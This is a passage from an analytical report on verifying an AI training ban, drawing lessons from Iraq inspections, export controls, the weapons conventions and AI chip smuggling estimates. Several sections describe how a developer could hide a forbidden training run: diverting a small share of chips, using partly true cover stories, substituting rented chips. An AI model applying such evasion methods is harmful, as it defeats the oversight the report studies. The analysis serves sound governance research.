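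UNMOVIC was judging its own work and its predecessor's, but outside evidence supports its judgment. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's military industries, defected in 1995. He and other senior Iraqis told interviewers that inspections had deterred them from restarting banned work. After the invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

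The missile record is the best evidence that monitoring changed what Iraq did, because the banned work stopped when monitoring began and resumed when the inspectors left. The comparison is imperfect, since Iraq also had more money in the later period, after the Council raised and then removed the limit on its oil sales.

The dates also suggest that inspections mattered more than import notices. The missile monitoring system was running by September 1994, about twenty months before Iraq had to file its first notice, so the notices can't be why the early projects stopped. Supplier governments' duty to report also did not stop Iraq from resuming missile work after 1998. The notices may still have made inspections more efficient by helping inspectors decide where to look, but there is no sign that they would have worked alone.

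The system was less successful at convincing people that the old weapons were gone. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons and the documents about them. Inspectors later found traces of chemicals where Iraq said it had disposed of them, but could not confirm the amounts. In April 1995, UNSCOM still could not account for the ingredients of at least 200 tons of the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC warned that making a country prove a negative leads to endless inspections. An AI company that deleted its computing logs before the first inspection could create the same difficulty, even if it had never trained a forbidden model.

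The baseline also went out of date after inspectors left. UNMOVIC's spokesman told RFE/RL (2004) that its teams had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment in Iraq, but that the continuing destruction of sites was eroding the agency's knowledge of the country's capabilities.

### The special conditions in Iraq

Iraq had lost a war, and the UN Security Council was acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time and to examine anything they considered relevant. Iraq also paid for much of the work, first from its frozen assets and later from 0.8% of the revenue from permitted oil sales.

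According to the rules for the import mechanism, no other system of export or import control came with such inspection rights. Some Council members voted for the mechanism despite misgivings. Egypt objected that it had no time limit, and Russia insisted that it set no precedent. UNMOVIC later judged that its own powers of access were unlikely to be a model for other inspections.

Even with these powers, the inspectors depended on the permanent members of the UN Security Council staying united, and Iraq tried to exploit their disagreements. The United States and China could veto any resolution imposing similar inspections on themselves, so an AI agreement would need their consent to inspections.

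## When purchases reveal a hidden activity, and when they mislead

A purchase can point to a hidden activity if the buyer buys more of an item than the declared purpose explains, or a different kind. This reasoning, here called inference from excess, works when an honest buyer would be much less likely than a violator to place the same order. UNSCOM used it to help expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995. A few years later, American intelligence agencies used it to conclude, wrongly, that Iraq was again trying to enrich uranium.

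### Thirty-nine tons of growth media

In 1988, an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tons of growth media. Iraq later told UNSCOM that the agency had bought them for the Ministry of Health, whose hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections.

UNSCOM tested Iraq's claim that the growth media were for hospitals in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. Media spoil quickly once opened, so diagnostic laboratories normally get them in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but these came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most and consisted of types suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin,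 a poison that paralyses the muscles.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But the Ministry of Health had kept buying small quantities through its own import office, including kilogram amounts of two media only months after the other agency had bought 2¼ tons of them. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17 tons had gone to hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed this material and all the records after the 1991 war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had resupplied the affected hospitals from the stock still in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

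### From the missing media to Al Hakam

Much of the evidence about purchases came from outside Iraq. In December 1994, UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials. According to JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession*, Israel supplied papers showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold 10 tons of growth media. Iraq denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but a potential supplier confirmed that it had.

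Sales papers could not show how much of the media remained or what Iraq had done with the rest. Inspectors had to find the drums in storage, and the figure for hospital use came from Iraq's declarations. Identifying the factory was harder. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) recounts that governments gave UNSCOM the locations of many suspected sites, but Al Hakam was not among them, and none of those that inspectors visited belonged to the programme. Iraq had declared Al Hakam in May 1991 as a civilian plant. Inspectors who went there that September noticed air defences, bunker-style buildings and an odd distance between parts of the site. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that the plant's weak containment ruled out work with dangerous germs.

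Import records would have been a poor guide to Al Hakam's equipment. Iraq had contracted to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter from a foreign supplier, but the supplier could not get an export licence. The plant instead received nine large fermenters from a veterinary laboratory near Baghdad, a transfer that would not appear in any foreign sales records.

Inspectors could compare equipment with the work Iraq said it was used for. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, describes a spray dryer on a production line that supposedly made a bacterial pesticide. The dryer could produce particles too small to settle on crops but the right size to stay in the air and reach deep into the lungs. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, stresses that only people who knew the production process well could spot such details.

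In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed all the information it had and tried to compile a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can account for. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), the review strengthened the suspicion about Al Hakam, and inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. In February 1995, UNSCOM told Iraq it had concluded that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Iraq denied this until 1 July, when it admitted producing biological agents there but not putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamel defected in August, Iraq also admitted filling bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995) gives Iraq's figures for Al Hakam's output in 1990: about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425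 litres of anthrax.

Both the missing media and the sanctions put pressure on Iraq. It wanted the Security Council to lift the sanctions, and had offered to address the biological question if the prospects of this happening looked good.

UNSCOM could not tell from even this large an excess how much agent Iraq had made. It suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing media. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that the figures still did not add up, and that UNSCOM thought Iraq could have made several times more toxin than it declared. Years later, a former worker in the programme told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, that Iraq had used about 550 kg of the "lost" media to make undeclared anthrax.

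The excess also did not show where all the production had taken place. Inspectors had visited a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant in Baghdad several times since 1991 and judged it legitimate. They did not learn that it had also made botulinum toxin until Iraq told them in August 1995.

In May and June 1996, Iraqi workers blew up every building at Al Hakam under the supervision of a 20-person UNSCOM team (United Nations, 1996). They also destroyed some 28 tons of growth media and chemical ingredients, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). Samples taken from a dump at the site in 1996 contained raised levels of anthrax spores, although the first samples, taken five years earlier, had revealed nothing.

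### The aluminium tubes

In 2000, Iraq's military industries set out to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm across and 900 mm long. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order, at about $15 a tube, from a trader in Baghdad to a company in Jordan, then to an Australian dealer and a Chinese factory. Western intelligence agencies found out, and in 2001 Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000 tubes.

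The CIA believed that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. It inferred from the size of the order that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. It also argued that the tubes' precise dimensions and finish made no sense for any other use. Iraq's order therefore seemed to show both signs of excess, in quantity and in quality.

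Iraq said it wanted the tubes for short-range rockets. Experts at the US Department of Energy's laboratories thought this was the more likely use, because the tubes were far from ideal for centrifuges. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* points out that their dimensions and alloy were identical to those of tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s. The tubes' precision also had an ordinary explanation. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the argument that unskilled engineers would copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they could, which would require high-quality tubes. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies voted on the question for a joint assessment. A majority supported the CIA's view that the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department, which had the centrifuge experts, voted against it, and the dispute continued.

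The IAEA could investigate inside Iraq once inspections resumed. By 14 February 2003, it had verified that Iraq was making such rockets, but it was still examining whether the tubes might be for centrifuges. Iraq gave it design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples, and IAEA experts interviewed Iraqi staff. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, presented to the Security Council on 7 March, Iraqi engineers had set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and a series of committees then changed the specifications.

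The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records that its teams had carried out 237 inspections by 17 March and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but had run out of time to finish their review.

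American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion also concluded that rockets best explained the tube order. A Senate committee found that the CIA had wrongly matched the tubes to a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. A presidential commission blamed the intelligence agencies' error on a failure to do proper technical analysis, according to the excerpts in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005).

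This case also involved a false cover story. The owner of the Jordanian company told the Australian dealer that the tubes would become flanges and pulleys for cars, and the dealer received a letter from a Canadian firm confirming this. When Albright telephoned the man who had signed the letter, he turned out to be the Jordanian company's owner. But UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes this way for any purpose, so the buyers had reason to lie even if they only wanted the tubes for rockets.

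Records of a purchase can also be fake. Several governments gave the IAEA documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries.

### Why one inference worked and the other failed

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons programme has a 1 in 10 chance of placing an order like the one for growth media, and a hospital system has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A weapons programme is then 1,000 times more likely than a hospital system to place the order. An investigator who had put the chance of a weapons programme at 1% should now raise it to about 91%.

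The CIA had to judge whether the tubes were for a centrifuge plant or a rocket factory. A rocket factory copying the old design would have ordered exactly these tubes, while a centrifuge plant would probably have ordered something different. The order should therefore have made a centrifuge programme seem less likely relative to a rocket programme.

A purchase is strong evidence of a hidden activity when lawful demand for the item is low and known, the activity has few substitutes for it, and investigators can show that the buyer's cover story is false. The tubes case shows that investigators also need to rule out other secrets the buyer might be keeping.

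### AI chips under the same conditions

Lawful demand for AI chips is substantial and not well known. Iraq bought at least 195 times as much bacterial growth media as its hospitals used in a year. A company whose lawful work needed 100,000 chips would have to buy 19.5 million to reach the same proportion, almost all of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. But it could do a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP over a year with about 8,000 extra chips, an excess of 8%.

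Any growing company can explain an extra 8% as room for new customers. Commercial demand for AI is growing so fast that an order for twice the chips a company needs today could be ordinary planning. Investigators also lack a figure like the 200 kg for hospitals, because the number of chips a chatbot needs depends on how many people use it, how large the model is and how long it runs for each answer.

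Developers can also substitute rented or older chips for new ones, much as Al Hakam used fermenters from a veterinary laboratory. Substitution is harder for the largest training runs, because few places have 100,000 suitable chips to spare.

The biggest difficulty may be that a cover story can be mostly true. Iraq's hospital story was entirely false, but a developer that says its chips run a chatbot may be telling the truth about 92% of them while using the rest for forbidden training, and an investigator who checks will find real users. Buyers who do lie may be doing so because of export controls. Known smuggling cases show that companies will disguise a destination to get chips they cannot lawfully buy, and they may want those chips for permitted work. Their secrecy is then only weak evidence of forbidden training, just as Iraq's secrecy about the tubes was only weak evidence of a nuclear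 program.

### Purchases that might still stand out

Networking equipment is the nearest parallel to the 25 kg drums. Large training runs need far more fast links between chips than inference does. If an operator declares that its data centre will only serve small models, but orders enough switches and optical cable to join 50,000 chips into one fast network, it has bought a kind of network that its declared purpose doesn't require. This is weaker evidence than the drums, which hospitals had no use for. A cloud company might want the faster network to be able to rent the same hall to any customer, including one with a permitted training run.

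Power contracts and cooling equipment mainly show the size of a site. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. A company that declares 20,000 chips needs only 28 megawatts, so a contract for 140 would be a reason to look for undeclared chips. It would not prove there are any, since companies often reserve power years before they need it. It also would not help distinguish training from inference, because both use large amounts of electricity.

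A buyer with many chips and no customers would be the most suspicious. Suppose a company says it rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If they were always rented, it would earn about $1.75 billion a year, and investigators could ask for the invoices and contact the customers. If the company earned a tenth of that, about 90,000 chips would need another explanation. The business might have failed, or the chips might be doing permitted research or secret military work that involves no forbidden training. Inspectors would have to go inside to find out, as the IAEA did with the rockets.

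This check would probably miss a developer with a successful product. Moving 8% of its chips to a forbidden run would cut its revenue by at most 8%, and a drop that small could just as easily come from a few idle servers.

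## Export controls without inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, and the countries in the Australia Group license exports of equipment that could be used to make them. But no international body has the power to routinely check what laboratories do with that equipment. Iraq was an exception, because UN inspectors there could follow a suspicious purchase into the building where it ended up. An AI agreement that monitored only chip sales would similarly leave the use of those chips unchecked.

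### Listed goods and banned purposes

The export controls grew out of a 1984 finding by UN investigators that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. There was clear evidence that Iraq had bought many of the materials through ordinary trade. Several countries began to require export licences for the chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers exploited the differences. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their rules, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a booklet from the Romanian government's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia had proposed the meeting, and the participants became known as the Australia Group. The group extended its controls to biological weapons in the early 1990s.

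The Australia Group is informal, and its members accept no legal obligations. Brockmann (2025) explains in *The Australia Group at 40* that 42 states and the European Union now decide by consensus on five common control lists. Two cover chemicals and chemical equipment, and the other three cover biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides each export licence application itself.

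A firm that wants to export a 500-litre fermenter, for example, must apply for a licence. Officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. If they refuse, they tell the other members, who have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without consultation. A "catch-all" rule covers unlisted items. The exporter needs permission if its government warns that the goods may be for weapons, and must alert the government if it knows that they are.

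The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans purposes instead of listed items. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) defines the convention's central rule, the general-purpose criterion, as prohibiting everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention allows a clinic to keep a few vials of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms. A government would violate the treaty by putting the same toxin in a warhead, or by making barrels of it with no medical justification. An export control list can name the toxin, but its entry doesn't distinguish between these three cases.

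Lists also lag behind science. The criterion already covers undiscovered viruses, but the Australia Group has to identify a new danger and agree on how to describe it before adding it to its lists. Brockmann credits the group with agreeing on list changes more consistently than other export control bodies, but it meets at most twice a year. In August 2026, the chair of the talks on strengthening the convention mentioned recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

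The convention has no inspectorate to apply its broad rule. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories and biodefence work every year. CBW Events (2025) counted returns from a record 117 of roughly 190 members for 2025, but nobody verifies the returns. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

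### What export licences could not reach

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

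The Australia Group did not cover biology until the Soviet programme was nearly over, so the programme should not count as a failure of the group. Stricter export controls would probably have changed little anyway, because the Soviet Union had its own microbiologists, germ collections and equipment makers. Visits were more informative. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was offensive, despite their hosts' denials.

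A smaller country might also find most of what it needs at home. Breweries grow yeast in large steel tanks, and vaccine plants grow disease-causing germs, separate them from the liquid and sometimes freeze-dry them. A weapons programme needs many of the same steps. Brewery tanks are not built to keep germs from escaping, so growing anthrax in them would be dangerous, but a government that cared little about its workers could adapt the tanks. If the equipment is already in the country, there is no new sale to license.

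If a programme does need imports, it can look for a seller outside the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Australia Group* (2023) lists China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Brazil among the countries that neither belong to the group nor formally follow its rules. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Countries outside the group may still have strict controls. The Security Council has required every state to have export controls since 2004, and Brockmann notes that Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the group's lists. But members share their refusals confidentially, so if Germany refuses a buyer, a government outside the group may unknowingly approve the same sale.

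Some transfers give customs officers almost nothing to inspect. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a synthesis company as a computer file and receive the DNA in small tubes. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Many synthesis companies check orders against the sequences of dangerous germs, so the most useful check happens at the company rather than at the border.

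Scientists can share know-how in an email or a conversation. The Australia Group's rules cover such intangible transfers, and Brockmann reports that concern has shifted towards them as scientists in different countries work together on dual-use research. Licensing offices still depend on scientists to recognise that an exchange needs a licence and to apply for one.

### Chemical weapons, where inspectors add to the licences

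The Australia Group also licenses exports of chemicals, but a treaty provides inspections for these as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own general-purpose criterion, along with lists of chemicals, compulsory declarations and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Australia Group | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
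|---|---|---|---|
| In operation since | 1985 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 42 states and the EU | About 190 states | 193 states |
| What it restricts | Exports of listed items, plus a catch-all | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose |
| Declarations of sites | None | Yearly, unverified, often missing | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | None | Yes |

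Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in inks and dyes and one chemical step away from mustard gas. An exporter in an Australia Group country needs a licence to sell it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the buyer's government also has to declare any plant that uses more than a tonne of it a year, and plants that use more than ten tonnes are open to inspection. Inspectors can look at the equipment, read the plant's records and ask what became of the chemical, whereas the licensing office had to rely on what the buyer said. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, but exporting and importing governments still often declare figures that don't match.

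Syria cheated under this system too. It stayed out of the treaty until 2013 and built its arsenal partly with imports. The British government has said chemicals supplied by British companies in the 1980s were probably used to make Syrian nerve agents. Syria joined under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

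Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate that autumn. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that is not on any of the treaty's lists. This still violated the treaty, because the general-purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon.

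Routine inspections cover the plants that governments declare. A member has to demand a "challenge inspection" to reach an undeclared one, and no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. OPCW experts questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration for a decade without resolving them. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number Syria had declared. Still, destroying the declared stockpile removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that export controls could not address because they were already in Syria.

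### The protocol that the United States rejected

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty some of the same tools. By 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. Under it, governments would have declared the sites most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would have visited some of them at random, made further visits to clear up questions about declarations, and investigated suspected violations if a member demanded it.

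The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July 2001 and said that no changes could save it. One of his main reasons, given in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that inspectors could not monitor biology the way they monitored chemical weapons. The chemicals that go into such weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment. Because there are few such plants, for economic reasons, inspectors can visit them all, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological site of some size could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing.

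Mahley argued that the protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of sites, and that inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 100 of them and received five visits a year, a weapons programme at a randomly chosen site would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit in any year. Most visits would also have gone to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

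Mahley expected a visit to reveal little evidence at a guilty site and too much confidential information at an innocent one. Competitors can infer the size of a plant's market from its capacity, and how it keeps costs down from the arrangement of its equipment. The United States also had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and did not want to expose it. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley said in 2010 that one American concern had been how many people saw the chemical treaty as the model.

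Supporters of the protocol thought that the United States was applying the wrong test. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the formal rejection, argued that the protocol was designed to make cheating harder rather than to catch every violation. A government would prefer to hide a weapons programme in a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy dual-use equipment. If it had to declare the plant and might receive inspectors there, it would have to move the work to a secret site, where any activity that was discovered would look suspicious.

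Rosenberg also disputed the claim that inspections would endanger secrets. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits, and all concluded that inspectors could increase confidence in compliance while protecting confidential information. The United States had already accepted more intrusive inspections under the chemical treaty. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the protocol's impact on American facilities should be manageable. The United States had also asked for several of the weaknesses it now complained about, including a ban on taking samples during visits and loopholes for biodefence sites.

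The Acronym Institute reported that the European Union and 11 associated countries did not share the American view that the protocol's costs would outweigh its benefits. But according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the talks required consensus, so the American refusal stopped them even though some delegates wanted to continue. Agreement was uncertain anyway, because China, Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and Libya also had serious objections.

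Mahley was probably right that visits would miss a lot. In Iraq, inspectors with much stronger powers had been to a vaccine plant several times without realising that it had made botulinum toxin. His conclusion that the protocol should be rejected is harder to accept, because a government that can't predict what inspectors will notice may decide not to risk making weapons, and rejecting the protocol left the convention with no inspections.

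### The working group since 2022

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

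Even a finished report would not create an inspectorate. Its main step on verification would be to have the convention's 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss possible measures. In August, delegates were still arguing over whether those measures could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, though the United States also held up some passages. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode without an agreement.

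The United States has proposed using AI to help verify the convention. It presented the idea to other members in December 2025, when many aspects were still unresolved, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The working group began its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

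### The dispute over the Australia Group

Export licences have been among the hardest subjects in these talks. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. The importers rely on Article X of the convention, which Shearer, Vahey and colleagues describe as requiring members to cooperate and give one another the broadest access to biology for peaceful purposes.

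Many non-aligned states, most of them developing countries, say that the Australia Group breaks this promise. They object that the group chooses its own members, meets in private, and makes rules for everyone else's purchases. In 2001, one delegation wanted all parallel export control bodies dissolved once the protocol took effect. China has since taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where it has put forward three resolutions on the peaceful use of technology.

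The group's members say that they refuse a sale only if they have a well-founded concern about weapons, and that licensing has very little effect on total trade. The booklet from the National Agency for Export Controls adds that licences make sensitive trade more visible and give governments the authority to stop a sale. Members hope licensing will make a weapons programme slower and more expensive. There is some evidence for this, since Iraq had to take fermenters for Al Hakam from a veterinary laboratory when a foreign supplier could not get an export licence.

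The group says its measures affect sales to only a small number of countries. Members cite this narrow reach as proof of restraint, but critics object to it. Inspections might ease the dispute, because a buyer under suspicion could open its laboratory to inspectors. Without inspections, the buyer depends on the seller's government to believe its explanation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

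A licence for AI chips has the same basic limit as a licence for a fermenter, because officials decide on the sale before anyone has used the equipment. A state with its own chip factories would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union, and buyers could turn to sellers outside any export control group. Mahley's worry about secrets would also apply to AI companies, since a record of how a company uses its chips could reveal what it plans to release.

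However, an AI ban could be much easier to define than a ban on biological weapons. Inspectors applying the general-purpose criterion have to judge what a laboratory's work is for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP whatever the purpose, so inspectors would have to measure the computation but wouldn't have to judge the developer's intentions. Chips also don't multiply, so a developer who needs 1,000 more has to obtain each one, whereas a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from one vial.

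Large AI sites are also much more visible than biological laboratories. A weapons programme could fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant, but 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts of power and matching cooling. The 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide would fill about 200 clusters of that size, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. By Mahley's test, the largest training runs are closer to chemical weapons than to biological ones.

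This advantage depends on a high threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, and the world's chips could form about 20,000 clusters of that size, though many would share a building. The draft treaty would limit clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 chips, and the world's chips could form more than a million clusters of that size. Inspectors looking for clusters that small would face the same difficulty Mahley described for biology.

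## Tracking AI chips from the seller to their location

Inspectors could not search every building that might hold 16 AI chips, so they would first need custody of the chips, which means knowing who holds each one and where it is. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it does not have custody of the chips its companies sell abroad. Hundreds of thousands of them have probably reached China anyway.

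### How sellers lose track of chips

AI chips ought to be easy to track. A few companies design them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Each chip has a serial number, and because an H100 costs around $30,000, keeping a record of each chip would add little to its price. Recent chips also store a secret key that can be used to verify their identity electronically.

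In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why chips are hard to track after the first sale. Chip designers often don't sell directly to the end user, and a chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Each company may know only its own customer, and a smuggler at the end of the chain has no reason to keep honest records. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, which makes it harder for American officials to notice or stop a diversion.

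### Estimates of smuggling into China

The lowest figures come from counting chips named in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. These counts leave out any chip not named in the documents, and smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys.

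Customs statistics suggest a much larger trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, but trade figures can also differ because countries record goods in transit differently.

The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times, using reported cases to choose plausible inputs. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buys in bulk and sends some of the chips to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips,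 with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. It discounts these for false or exaggerated reports, then scales them up for undiscovered smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, and Epoch AI combines the two calculations into an estimate of 660,000.

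| Estimate | Period | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | 50 shipments and 56 other chips, about $15 million | Counting chips named in public records |
| Epoch AI, customs data | 2024–2025 | A gap of $3.2 billion | Comparing Chinese and Malaysian figures |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Simulating smuggling routes |
| Epoch AI, full model | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Scaling up known diversions and resales |

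The biggest unknown in Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggling that is detected. If it is 80%, the true total is 1.25 times the known amount, and if it is 10%, the total is ten times the known amount. Epoch AI based its middle value of 25% on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The similarity between the estimates is also weaker evidence that they are right, because Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from the same CNAS work.

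Even the low end would matter for a training ban, because 290,000 H100s could form 290 clusters, each large enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in a month.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors charged Liaw and two others with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Reuters).

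The indictment alleges that the servers went to a front company and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Some of the alleged methods would defeat a careless inspection. Vozpópuli's *Three people have been charged in a scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes staged audits and a hair dryer used to move labels onto "dummy" servers.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the full $2.5 billion and Liaw's part in it are still allegations. The indictment specifies only $510 million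 worth of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025.

The size of the orders could have raised suspicion earlier. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

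### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000.

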